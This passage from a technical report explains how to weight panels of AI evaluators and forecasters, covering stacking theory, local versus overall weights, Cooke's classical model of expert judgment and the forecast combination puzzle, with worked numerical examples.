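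Their theorems depend on a condition called local separation. Let I_k be the region of inputs on which model k has the best expected log score. The models are strongly separated, with constants L and ε, if the locally best model's log score exceeds every other model's by at least L in all but a fraction ε of cases. If L is 3, for example, the locally best model gives the actual outcome at least 20 times as much probability as any other model in those cases.

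Under separation, stacking gives each model a weight close to the share of cases in which it is best, and the size of its lead in those cases hardly matters. In one constructed example, a model that was best in 75% of cases received a weight of 0.755.

This leads to the main result on local choice. Let ρ be the largest share of inputs on which any one model is best. If the regions are known exactly, then

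(log score from choosing the best model for each input) − (log score from stacking) ≥ −log ρ,

apart from an error of order e^(−L) + ε. To see why, take an input in region k. Model k gives the actual outcome a probability p_k, and the other models give it almost none. The fixed average therefore gives it only about Pr(I_k) × p_k, while choosing model k gives it the full p_k. The loss from averaging is −log Pr(I_k), which is at least −log ρ because no region is larger than ρ.

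When one model is best on 90% of inputs, the guaranteed gain is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. When no model is best on more than half, it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The typical improvement in the probability given to the actual outcome is therefore at least 11% in the first case and at least a doubling in the second.

Suppose two evaluators always contradict each other, each with near certainty. If each is right on half the questions, an equal average gives every answer 50%, for a log score of −0.69, while choosing the right evaluator for each question gives a score near 0. If one is right on 90% of questions, a fixed 90/10 average gives the correct answer 90% on those questions and 10% on the rest, for an average score of −0.33. Choosing correctly therefore gains 0.33, three times the 0.11 guaranteed by −log ρ. The proof shows that the gain is close to the entropy of the division, −Σ Pr(I_k) log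 Pr(I_k), so −log ρ is only a lower bound. A specialist that is best on just a tenth of questions can improve the score by more than this bound, because fixed weights give it little influence on those questions.

The comparison is with the best fixed average. Yao and colleagues give a separate lower bound on stacking's gain over the best single model, roughly L(1 − ρ)(1 − ε) − log K, where K is the number of models. With two models, L = 3 and ε = 0, this bound is about 0.81 when ρ is 0.5, but it guarantees no gain when ρ is 0.9.

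AI evaluators will rarely be so well separated on yes-or-no questions. In the worked example ρ is 0.5, but knowing the type improved the log score by 0.09, far less than 0.69. If C states 90% on code and D states 60%, C's lead when both are right is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. The error term e^(−L) is then about 0.67, nearly as large as the bound. So the theorem is more useful for identifying which panels have the most to gain than for predicting how much an ordinary panel will gain.

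Local weights can also be more accurate than choosing one model per input. In the example, the best single evaluator of essays is right 80% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 83.2% of the time. Choosing C for code and D for essays would average 85%, compared with 86.6% for local weights.

### What if the regions are not known?

Knowing the regions exactly is a strong assumption, since it requires knowing both which model is better on each kind of input and which kind the current input is. The regions must also depend only on the input. An evaluator may happen to be right on a particular question, but a panel can use that advantage only if it can be predicted without the correct answer.

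Local weighting can beat overall weighting even when some questions are sorted into the wrong type. Suppose the panel in the worked example has accurate local records, but someone mistakes some code questions for essays and the same share of essays for code. The misfiled code questions are decided by majority vote and lose 10.8 points, while the misfiled essays are decided by C alone and lose 23.2. Local weighting would still do better until about 32% of questions were misfiled, assuming the misfiled questions are no harder than the others.

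The harder part is learning which evaluator is better from limited data, so Yao and colleagues' practical method uses a hierarchical prior that pulls local weights towards their average when little data supports them.

### When the mix of questions changes

Yao and colleagues' second argument for local weights is that an overall record depends on the test's mix of questions, so it goes out of date when the mix changes. A local record stays valid if the mix changes but performance within each type stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. This argument doesn't depend on strong separation.

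The old test was half code and half essays. The table shows the worked example's panel after the share of code questions changes, while each evaluator's accuracy on each type stays the same.

| Current mix | Overall weights from old test | Overall weights from a new test with the current mix | Local weights from old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% code | 79.6% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| 50% code | 81.2% | 81.2% | 86.6% |
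| 10% code | 82.8% | 82.8% | 83.9% |

When code makes up 90% of the questions, the old overall weights still produce a majority vote, and the panel does nearly 10 points worse than with local weights. A new test would raise C's overall record to 87% and give it enough weight to decide every question, which would recover most of the loss. But if the mix then shifted to 90% essays before another test, C would still decide every question, and the panel would be right only 63% of the time.

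Instead of running a new test, someone could reweight the old results to match the new mix of questions. That requires knowing how common each type of question was before and is now. Yao and colleagues warn that reweighting makes the estimates noisier, sometimes drastically, because a few old questions may have to represent many new ones. If the old results are already sorted by type, using each type's record directly is simpler and, in this example, more accurate.

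A small simulation by Yao and colleagues supports the argument. They fitted models to inputs concentrated around zero, then tested them on inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3. In the middle of the range, weights that varied with the input did about as well as exact inference with the correct model, and in the tails they did better. The simulation covered only one regression problem with a single input, so it gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be for AI evaluators.

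Let x be a question's type, z everything else about the question, and y the correct verdict. The mix of types can change, but the argument holds only if the distribution of z within each type, p(z | x), and the relation between questions and correct verdicts, p(y | x, z), stay the same.

The first condition fails when the questions within a type change. Suppose C is right on 95% of short programs and 70% of long ones, and 80% of the code questions in the test were short. C's local record is then 90%. If 80% of code questions are now long, C's true accuracy on code is 75%, and the local record is out of date in the same way as an overall one. Sorting by length as well would fix this but leave fewer past questions in each group.

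The second condition fails when the standard for a correct verdict changes, such as when new human experts mark essays more strictly. The evaluators must also stay the same, because an update to the underlying model can make an evaluator's past record misleading. A new prompt or rating scale can have the same effect. A change in which AI system wrote the answers can too, because evaluators may favor answers from their own model (self-preference).

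Finally, the old test must have included every type of question that the panel now judges. If legal contracts start to arrive but the test had only code and essays, the evaluators have no record on contracts. Their weights for contracts must then come from their overall record or from a guess about which tested type contracts most resemble.

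## What has expert elicitation learned from testing experts before weighting them?

Weights based on reliability are only as good as the test used to measure reliability. Risk analysts have been testing human experts since the 1980s, usually because they need to estimate a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The experts disagree, so the analysts have to decide how much weight to give each one.

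One widely used solution is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Experts first answer seed questions, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. How well each expert does determines how much weight their answers get on the target questions, the ones the study is meant to answer. Analysts have used the model to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Nearly all the evidence compares these performance weights with equal weights, so it is more useful for deciding whether to test experts than for deciding how closely the test should resemble the task.

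### How the classical model sets weights

Experts usually give three numbers for each question: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. If an expert had answered 50, 180 and 600, the true number would have fallen between their median and upper value.

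The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After N seed questions (typically about ten), the analyst works out the share of true values, s_i, that fell in each interval and compares it with the expert's probability, p_i:

r = 2N Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i).

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, and r is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, r roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the chance of getting an r at least this large under that distribution, so a higher score is better.

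An expert could do well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so the model also measures informativeness. Informativeness is how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with one spread evenly over the range of everyone's answers, using a logarithmic scale for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

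An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, but it is zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The table shows three imaginary experts after ten seed questions, before applying any cut-off.

| Expert | True values in each of the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 52% |
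| G | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 48% |
| H | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | under 1% |

A 90% interval should miss about one true value in ten. F's intervals missed one, G's missed three and H's six. H gave the narrowest intervals but gets almost no weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would remove H. G's intervals are about half as wide as F's, which nearly makes up for G's lower accuracy. The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, giving F's a weight of 52% and G's 48%.

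The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty. Cooke explains that with it, experts can expect the highest long-run score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so analysts often try several and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. That typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Analysts could instead search directly for the weights that give the combination the best score, as stacking does. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights often have little to do with how well each expert did, and because experts might slant their answers to get a result they want.

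### Weights that change from item to item

In the item-weights variant of the classical model, an expert's weight changes with the question. This differs from local weighting because the expert's statistical accuracy score stays the same for every question. Only the information score varies, depending on how narrow a distribution the expert gives for that question.

Suppose F is unusually sure about one target question and G is unusually unsure, so that F's information score is 1.0 and G's is 0.5. Multiplying each by the expert's accuracy score gives 0.68 for F and 0.16 for G, so F gets 81% of the weight. If F is very unsure about the next question and has an information score of 0.25, while G's is 1.0, G gets 65%. F's accuracy score is 0.68 for both questions, even if F knows a great deal about the first subject and nothing about the second.

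Item weights therefore rely on experts to know which questions they are good at. Cooke acknowledges this and cites anecdotal evidence that the weights work better as experts get more training in giving probabilities. An expert who is overconfident about one subject could gain influence on questions about that subject.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) provides the main evidence on item weights, from 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Item weights scored higher than fixed performance weights in 14 studies, lower in 6 and the same in 13. Many of the ties arose because a single expert had all the weight. These scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, and Colson and Cooke's code for testing on new questions worked only with fixed weights.

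### Do performance weights work on new questions?

The 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions each. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. The measure was the combined score, which is the combination's own statistical accuracy times its information, and the typical score with fixed performance weights was 3.36 times the score with equal weights. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which extreme ratios affect less.)

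This is weak evidence, because the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the weighted combination. An expert who did well on those questions by luck gets more weight, and the same luck then raises the combination's score.

Weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them, but the answers to target questions rarely become known. Researchers therefore cross-validate, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) did this for every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Cooke (2013) reports in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that performance weights did better in 45 of those studies (73%).

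Colson and Cooke preferred to use about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, since smaller sets made the weights too unstable. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But the typical ratio of scores fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

In their 2020 update, Cooke and colleagues extended the same test to 49 studies, including the earlier 33. Performance weights won in 42 of the 49, with a typical ratio of 1.63. If the results for the earlier 33 didn't change, performance weights won in all 16 added studies.

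Performance weights do better than equal weights on new questions only because they produce narrower distributions. At the 80% split, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but only about 75% of the statistical accuracy. The product of these ratios, 1.5, is close to the observed ratio of 1.44. In the update, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

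Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty, more than offset by the gain in information, but it may be more serious than that. In a study with ten seed questions, each test set has only two. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated expert would then average about 0.56, and an expert whose 90% intervals contained the truth only 80% of the time would still average about 0.48. An average of 0.43 therefore suggests that the performance-weighted panels were noticeably overconfident. Someone who needs 90% intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time might reasonably prefer equal weights.

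For single best guesses, most of the improvement came from combining the experts' whole distributions, not from weighting experts by performance. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the item-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted one. Equal weights therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did. In the ground beef example, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200. These comparisons also used the seed questions that had set the weights.

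Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was the closer one in 74% of 75 million predictions on new questions. Those predictions come from splitting the same few studies in many ways, so their number is less impressive than it looks.

Performance weights help most when a panel includes a very good expert. In the 2020 update, the typical ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. In a study of obstetric fistula repair, by contrast, all eight experts did poorly on the full set of ten seed questions. When Cooke set the weights using only one or two of those questions, an expert could score high by luck and receive most of the weight. Performance weights beat equal weights in just 21 of the 55 possible cases.

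Ecologists outside Cooke's group were more cautious about the benefits. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to 58 people in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's judgments, but that nobody can count on that improvement in advance.

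### The dispute over performance weights

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions outside the set used to fit it, and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each individual question honestly. These two questions have shaped much of the later debate.

To test whether performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used the new weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke report mixed results from later tests of the same kind. Performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but there was no significant difference across 40.

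Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight towards whoever did badly on the missing question. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combination gives tails a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the combination gives only a 32% chance to the tail it now has to predict. Likewise, if the tester removes a head, the combination gives that head only a 32% chance.

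This problem is real, but the example depends on an exact tie. Leaving out one question at a time is fair, on average over many random samples, for any score that is a sum over questions. The classical model's p-value is not such a sum, so it is hard to say how much the bias affected Clemen's result.

In his *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke also reported a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The chance of that is about 0.0012 if the methods are equally good and the comparisons are independent, but they may not be independent because each study supplied two of them.

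Researchers also dispute how to measure success. The classical model sets weights using statistical accuracy times information, and most of its tests use the same product to score the result. Clemen suggested also checking how close the combined medians came to the truth, which plays no part in setting the weights. Cooke answered that the aim is to produce good distributions rather than good point estimates, and reported that an earlier study had found no significant difference between the medians. He added that a method doesn't automatically do best on the measure used to build it, citing likelihood-based weights that failed to produce the best likelihood scores.

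Cooke is right that performance weights can lose to equal weights on their own measure, as they did on new questions in 7 of the 33 studies. But his reply doesn't show that the measure balances accuracy against narrowness correctly. Performance weights win on new questions by giving up some accuracy for much narrower distributions, so a measure that penalised overconfidence more might favour equal weights.

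Clemen's question about honesty is harder to settle. The model scores experts on the overall pattern of their answers, so their best policy in the long run is to state probabilities that match what they believe on average. This is a weaker incentive than one that applies to each question separately. Cooke has long opposed the obvious alternative, which is to score every answer with a rule such as the log score and add up the results. In one of his examples, two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using every level from 5% to 95% equally often. It rains on exactly the share of days that the first forecaster states. For the second, it rains every time the forecast is 55% or more and never when it is 45% or less. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet they score higher on the quadratic score, a standard rule (0.835 against 0.665).

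They also score higher on the log score, at −0.31 versus −0.50. Cooke concludes that such rules can reward poor statistical accuracy. But someone deciding only whether to take an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. The same goes for an AI evaluator that has to pass or fail an answer. Someone can correct consistent errors in its confidence afterwards, but no correction would let the first forecaster tell wet days from dry ones as well as the second does. Statistical accuracy in Cooke's sense is therefore a poor basis for weighting evaluators when only their verdicts matter.

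Bolger and Rowe (2014) questioned performance weighting more broadly in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. One of their objections is that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They said it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Cooke complained in his reply, also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform in their evaluation.

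Those data do show very large differences between experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. The best expert's statistical accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, but these scores are p-values, which make such gaps look larger than they are. In the example above, F's score is several hundred times H's because H's intervals missed five more of the ten true values than F's did. Hemming and colleagues found that a single extra miss in 13 questions could lower the score from 0.93 to 0.53.

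Cooke's own calculations support both sides of the debate over how many seed questions are needed. Ten questions are enough to identify most of the worst experts, but not to rank the good ones. If one expert is perfectly calibrated and another gives 90% intervals that contain the true value only 60% of the time, the overconfident expert will still get the higher accuracy score on 14% of ten-question tests. If the second expert's intervals contain the true value 80% of the time, even 50 questions can't reliably separate the two.

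The cut-off makes this worse, because a small change in an expert's score can decide whether they get any weight. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

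### Do seed questions predict performance on the target questions?

Seed questions are only useful if the people who do well on them also do well on the target questions. The first step is to check whether experts differ consistently or only by chance. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers to each seed question among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only chance, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones.

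In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of panels made by shuffling answers among the experts. Chance would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that the differences between experts might be pure noise in about a fifth of the studies.

The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better across a set of seed questions, but not that they would also be better on the target questions. An expert who was tired throughout the seed questions, or who knew little about the topics the analysts happened to choose, would look consistently bad. Cross-validation has the same limitation because its test questions are also seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that its results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts come from something peculiar to the seed questions.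 In a few studies the true answers to target questions eventually became known, but in most they don't arrive in time to be useful.

Analysts therefore try to make the two sets of questions as similar as possible. Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that suitable seed questions should exist wherever real expertise does. For example, nobody will measure how toxic a dangerous substance is to people, but there may be measurements for other species, and experts can estimate those. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that a study of steel flows could use a seed question about the share of US pig iron consumed in Indiana.

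Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that performance on "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, doesn't predict performance on questions in an expert's own field. This suggests that skill at stating uncertainty may not carry over between subjects, and that a record from the wrong subject can be nearly useless for setting weights. Almanac questions would otherwise be a convenient substitute for questions in the expert's field, since anyone can look up the answers and every panel could use the same questions.

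It doesn't show how close the subject of the seed questions has to be to that of the target questions. General knowledge is very different from volcanology, but even a panel on volcanoes might have to judge both lava flows and ash clouds, and the classical model would give each volcanologist one accuracy score for both. Williams and colleagues pass on advice to prefer questions from the experts' own field to ones from a neighbouring field, and predictions to questions about the past. Hemming and colleagues add that seed questions should have the same format as the target questions, be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard, and be reviewed by at least two people who know the subject. This advice is sensible but rests mostly on judgment. Cooke and Goossens likewise describe the key question as whether people judge performance on the seed questions to be relevant.

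### How far the evidence carries over to AI evaluators

The studies above don't directly compare local with overall weighting. A direct comparison would test the same experts in several fields, weight them first by their performance in the field at hand and then by their performance across all the fields, and see which weights did better on new questions. The classical model's data mainly compare performance weights with equal weights. If performance weights do better, that supports using some record of performance, but an overall record might work just as well.

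The choice of seed questions bears more directly on whether trust should depend on the type of question. Seed questions from an expert's own field test only a small part of what the expert could be asked, but within the study the resulting accuracy score applies to every target question. An analyst following Cooke's practice would test AI evaluators on essays before they judge essays. The almanac finding is a reason to expect that test to give better weights than one that mixes code and essays, but code and essays may have more in common as tasks for an AI evaluator than almanac questions have with questions about volcanoes.

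Item weights are an even less certain guide because they depend on stated confidence. Suppose evaluator A from the first example, which is better than B at code but worse at essays, had a stated confidence of 95% on both, while B's was 80%. A rule that gave more weight to higher confidence would then favour A even on essays.

AI evaluators also avoid one of the main constraints on human panels, the number of seed questions they can be asked. Experts' time is expensive, and ten questions are a compromise between making the test reliable and keeping it short enough for experts to tolerate. An AI evaluator can answer thousands cheaply, so researchers who adapted the classical model to language models in 2026 were not limited to ten. It is still hard to find enough questions of the right type with reference labels that people can trust.

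## Do forecasts improve when forecasters are weighted by their record in similar situations?

Forecasting offers a more direct test than expert elicitation, because outcomes usually arrive soon enough for researchers to check which weights would have worked best. The forecasters may be people or statistical models. In a few studies, weights based on forecasters' records in similar situations (local weights) have beaten both equal weights and weights based on their overall records. But much of the literature is about how hard it is to beat equal weights at all, and the main reason for this difficulty affects local weights more than overall ones.

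### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, combined forecasts of economic growth in seven countries from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on a single predictor did well in some periods and countries and badly in others. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, were the ones least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance. Economists call this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle.

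Weighting forecasters by their recent record is a form of local weighting that treats the latest questions as the similar ones. These results are evidence against that form, but weaker evidence against the others. A model that was accurate in the last recession may well be accurate in the next, even if being accurate last quarter gives a model no advantage this quarter.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that equal weights often beat estimated weights because of errors in the estimates. The best weights depend on each forecaster's true accuracy, which someone has to estimate from a limited number of past forecasts, while equal weights require no estimation.

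Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the algebra. Suppose two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, and the first gets weight w. If w is fixed, the error variance of the combination is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

If w is an estimate that is independent of the new forecasts, the variance becomes

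V(average w) + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂).

The second term is the cost of estimating the weight. It grows as the estimate gets noisier and as the forecasts disagree more.

For example, suppose two forecasters' errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight for the better forecaster is 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4% worse. A weight of 0.7 also gives 0.625, because it is also 0.1 away from the best weight. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if they are typically off by less than 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the weights that accurately takes about 23 past forecasts from each forecaster.

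A record of 100 forecasts would be plenty for estimating one overall weight, but splitting it evenly among five types of question leaves 20 for each, which is slightly too few. If the forecasters differed more, with variances of 1 and 4, the best weight for the more accurate one would be 0.8. Equal weights would then be 56% worse than the best weights, and a handful of past forecasts would usually be enough to improve on equal weights.

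Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues show the same pattern. They estimated weights for two forecasts from 30 past observations and repeated the exercise a million times. When the forecasts were equally accurate, using the full formula for the best weights raised the error variance by 3% to 4%. A simpler formula that ignored the correlation between the forecasts did almost no harm in most cases. When one forecast was much better, both formulas could cut the variance by about 15%.

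Differences that large may be uncommon. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the most that can be gained from the best weights is often too small to offset the error in estimating them. Small gains are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two combinations of the same models must have surprisingly different weights before the usual tests can tell them apart. If a set of weights fails to beat equal weights in one study, that is therefore weak evidence that the weights were useless.

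Overall, the evidence for elaborate weighting is still discouraging. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, describe the improvements over equal weights as marginal and find no consensus on the best method. Lee and Lee (2025), in a second paper called *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, cite a review of 32 studies in which complexity usually harmed accuracy. Their method starts from the plain average and departs from it only where past data suggest that a particular forecast adds information. On monthly US economic data, it was significantly more accurate than the plain average.

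For a panel of AI evaluators, badly estimated weights are likely to matter less when only the verdicts are used than when the panel reports probabilities, because many different sets of weights produce the same verdicts.

### Weighting people by what they add to the crowd

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a way of weighting people that clearly beat the plain average. Their contribution-weighted model measures how much worse the crowd's forecasts would have been without each person. The contribution of person j is

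C_j = average of (S_i − S_i without j),

where S_i is the score of the crowd's average forecast on question i, and the average covers the questions that j answered. The score is quadratic and runs from 0 to 100, with 75 for a fifty-fifty forecast on a yes-or-no question. Anyone whose contribution is zero or negative gets no weight, and everyone else gets a weight proportional to their contribution.

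Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. The average is 60%, which scores 84. Without the first person, the average would be 45% and the score 69.75, so that person's contribution is 14.25. Removing the second person wouldn't change the average, so that person's contribution is 0. Removing the third would raise the score to 93.75, so that person's contribution is −9.75.

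A forecaster's average score is less useful for telling forecasters apart than their contribution to the crowd's accuracy. Forecasters share information and tend to be right or wrong together, and when nearly everyone gets a question right, a good score on it is little evidence that someone knows more than the others. A forecaster's contribution depends mostly on the questions where they disagreed with the crowd.

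Budescu and Chen tested the model on 420 volunteers who had each answered at least 10 of the 104 questions about current events on the website Forecasting ACE. They set the weights for each question using all the other questions. The contribution-weighted average scored 88.26 and the plain average scored 83.73, so weighting closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Choosing whom to include mattered more than the exact weights, since an equally weighted average of the 220 people with positive contributions scored 86.46.

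Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than equal weights, with 77.35 for all 420 people and 80.07 for the best 220. That may be peculiar to this data set, because the same kind of weights usually beat equal weights in later work on a larger tournament.

These weights used forecasters' overall records. Budescu and Chen also calculated contributions separately for five subjects. They then tested the method on 90 new questions, using only results already known when each forecast was due. The table shows the scores by subject, with the number of questions in brackets.

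| Subject | Original questions: equal weights | Original questions: subject weights | New questions: equal weights | New questions: subject weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 86.36 (45) | 91.67 | 84.26 (49) | 91.13 |
| Policy | 84.33 (32) | 91.51 | 81.74 (25) | 84.35 |
| Military | 84.78 (19) | 87.71 | 85.41 (15) | 92.46 |
| Business | 83.52 (23) | 90.00 | 82.75 (19) | 82.97 |
| Economy | 77.85 (16) | 81.73 | 83.73 (16) | 78.59 |

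Averaged over the original questions in the table, subject weights gained 5.4 points over equal weights, while overall contribution weights gained 4.5. On the new questions, subject weights gained 3.5 points and overall weights gained 4.3. Both comparisons are imperfect because some questions belong to several subjects and the people in each group differ. But the new questions are the fairer test, and the results on them don't support splitting the records by subject.

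Most of the harm from subject weights came in economics. The original set had only 16 economics questions, and only 10 people had answered enough of them and made a positive contribution. Subject weights improved forecasts on those questions but made them five points worse on the new ones. With so short a record, the weights may have favored people who had merely been lucky.

### Is forecasting skill general or specific to a subject?

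In the Forecasting ACE data, people who improved the group's forecasts in one subject tended to improve them in the others too. The link was strongest among military, policy and political questions, and Budescu and Chen suggest that the best forecasters share a general skill in geopolitics. If so, a forecaster's overall record across those subjects draws on more data than a record in just one, and is nearly as relevant.

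Their second study suggests that skill may carry over less well in economics. It used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who predicted inflation and GDP growth from 1999 to 2011. Of these forecasters, 27% improved the group's forecasts of both, 41% improved just one, and 32% improved neither. If improving the inflation forecast and improving the GDP forecast were unrelated, about half would have improved just one, so the two records were only weakly related.

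Part of the reason may be that almost nobody could forecast GDP. The group's average scored 53.39 on GDP, below the 57.15 from giving all seven possible ranges equal probability. Contributions to such poor forecasts could be largely luck, and luck in one subject wouldn't predict skill in another. On inflation, where the forecasters knew slightly more, contribution weights raised the score from 57.86 to 60.97.

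The inflation forecasts also suggest that some expertise depends on the period. Of 76 forecasters with at least 10 predictions, 20 did well on average and improved the group's forecast 92% of the time. Another 15 scored below the know-nothing level on average, but their average contribution was still positive. They were useful only in some periods, with some starting badly and improving and others doing the reverse. Budescu and Chen call this local expertise and think they relied on cues that were informative only at certain times. Selecting forecasters by overall score would have excluded them even when they were useful.

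The largest body of evidence on human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared weighting methods in four groups of its forecasters in each of two years, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. Contribution weights beat the plain average in all eight cases, and weights based on past scores beat it in seven. Contribution weights added 4.1 to 6.1 points in the first year but only 0.5 to 3.9 in the second. The smallest gains were in teams whose plain average already scored over 95, which left little room for improvement.

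All of these weights came from records covering many subjects, including economics, business and military affairs. The results are good evidence that weighting forecasters by their overall record can produce better forecasts than weighting them equally, but they don't show whether weighting by their record in the subject at hand would do better.

Statistical models of the same forecasters also support a stable general skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted a method from school testing to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

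log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ,

where p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, used a related model that gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones. Its ability estimates from three years of the project predicted people's accuracy in the fourth year better than their average past scores did.

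But a model with one ability per person can't show that skill depends on the subject. In such a model, someone with a higher θ is more likely to be right on every question, so forecasters rank in the same order on every subject. The success of these models shows that a single number per person predicts future accuracy fairly well, but not whether separate numbers for military and economic questions would predict it better.

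Overall records often don't account for how hard the questions were, and the models do help with this. People in the tournament chose which questions to answer, so someone who chose easy ones would have a good average score. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts, one covering carmakers and the other telecoms companies. If the first has the better record, carmakers' earnings may just be easier to predict. The models can correct for this difference in difficulty when enough people answer overlapping sets of questions.

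AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with success, well above expertise in the subject. This supports using human forecasters' overall records within a broad field. But a field as broad as geopolitics includes most of the different kinds of situation that narrower records would separate, so the evidence is too thin to settle whether such records would add anything.

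### How local prediction pools work

The clearest evidence for local weights comes from statistical models. *Local prediction pools* (Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren, 2021) presents a method that weights forecasters by how well they did under similar conditions. The user first chooses variables that might affect which forecasters do well, such as the inflation rate or the weather. The values of those variables at the time of each forecast, past or new, determine that forecast's position.

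Their caliper method takes all the past cases within a set distance of the new case and averages each forecaster's log scores over them. If there are n such cases, forecaster k's local score is

L_k = (1/n) × Σ log p_k(y_i),

where p_k(y_i) is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that k gave to the actual outcome in case i. The weight is then

w_k = exp(nL_k) / Σ_j exp(nL_j),

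and the combined forecast is the weighted average of the forecasters' probability distributions.

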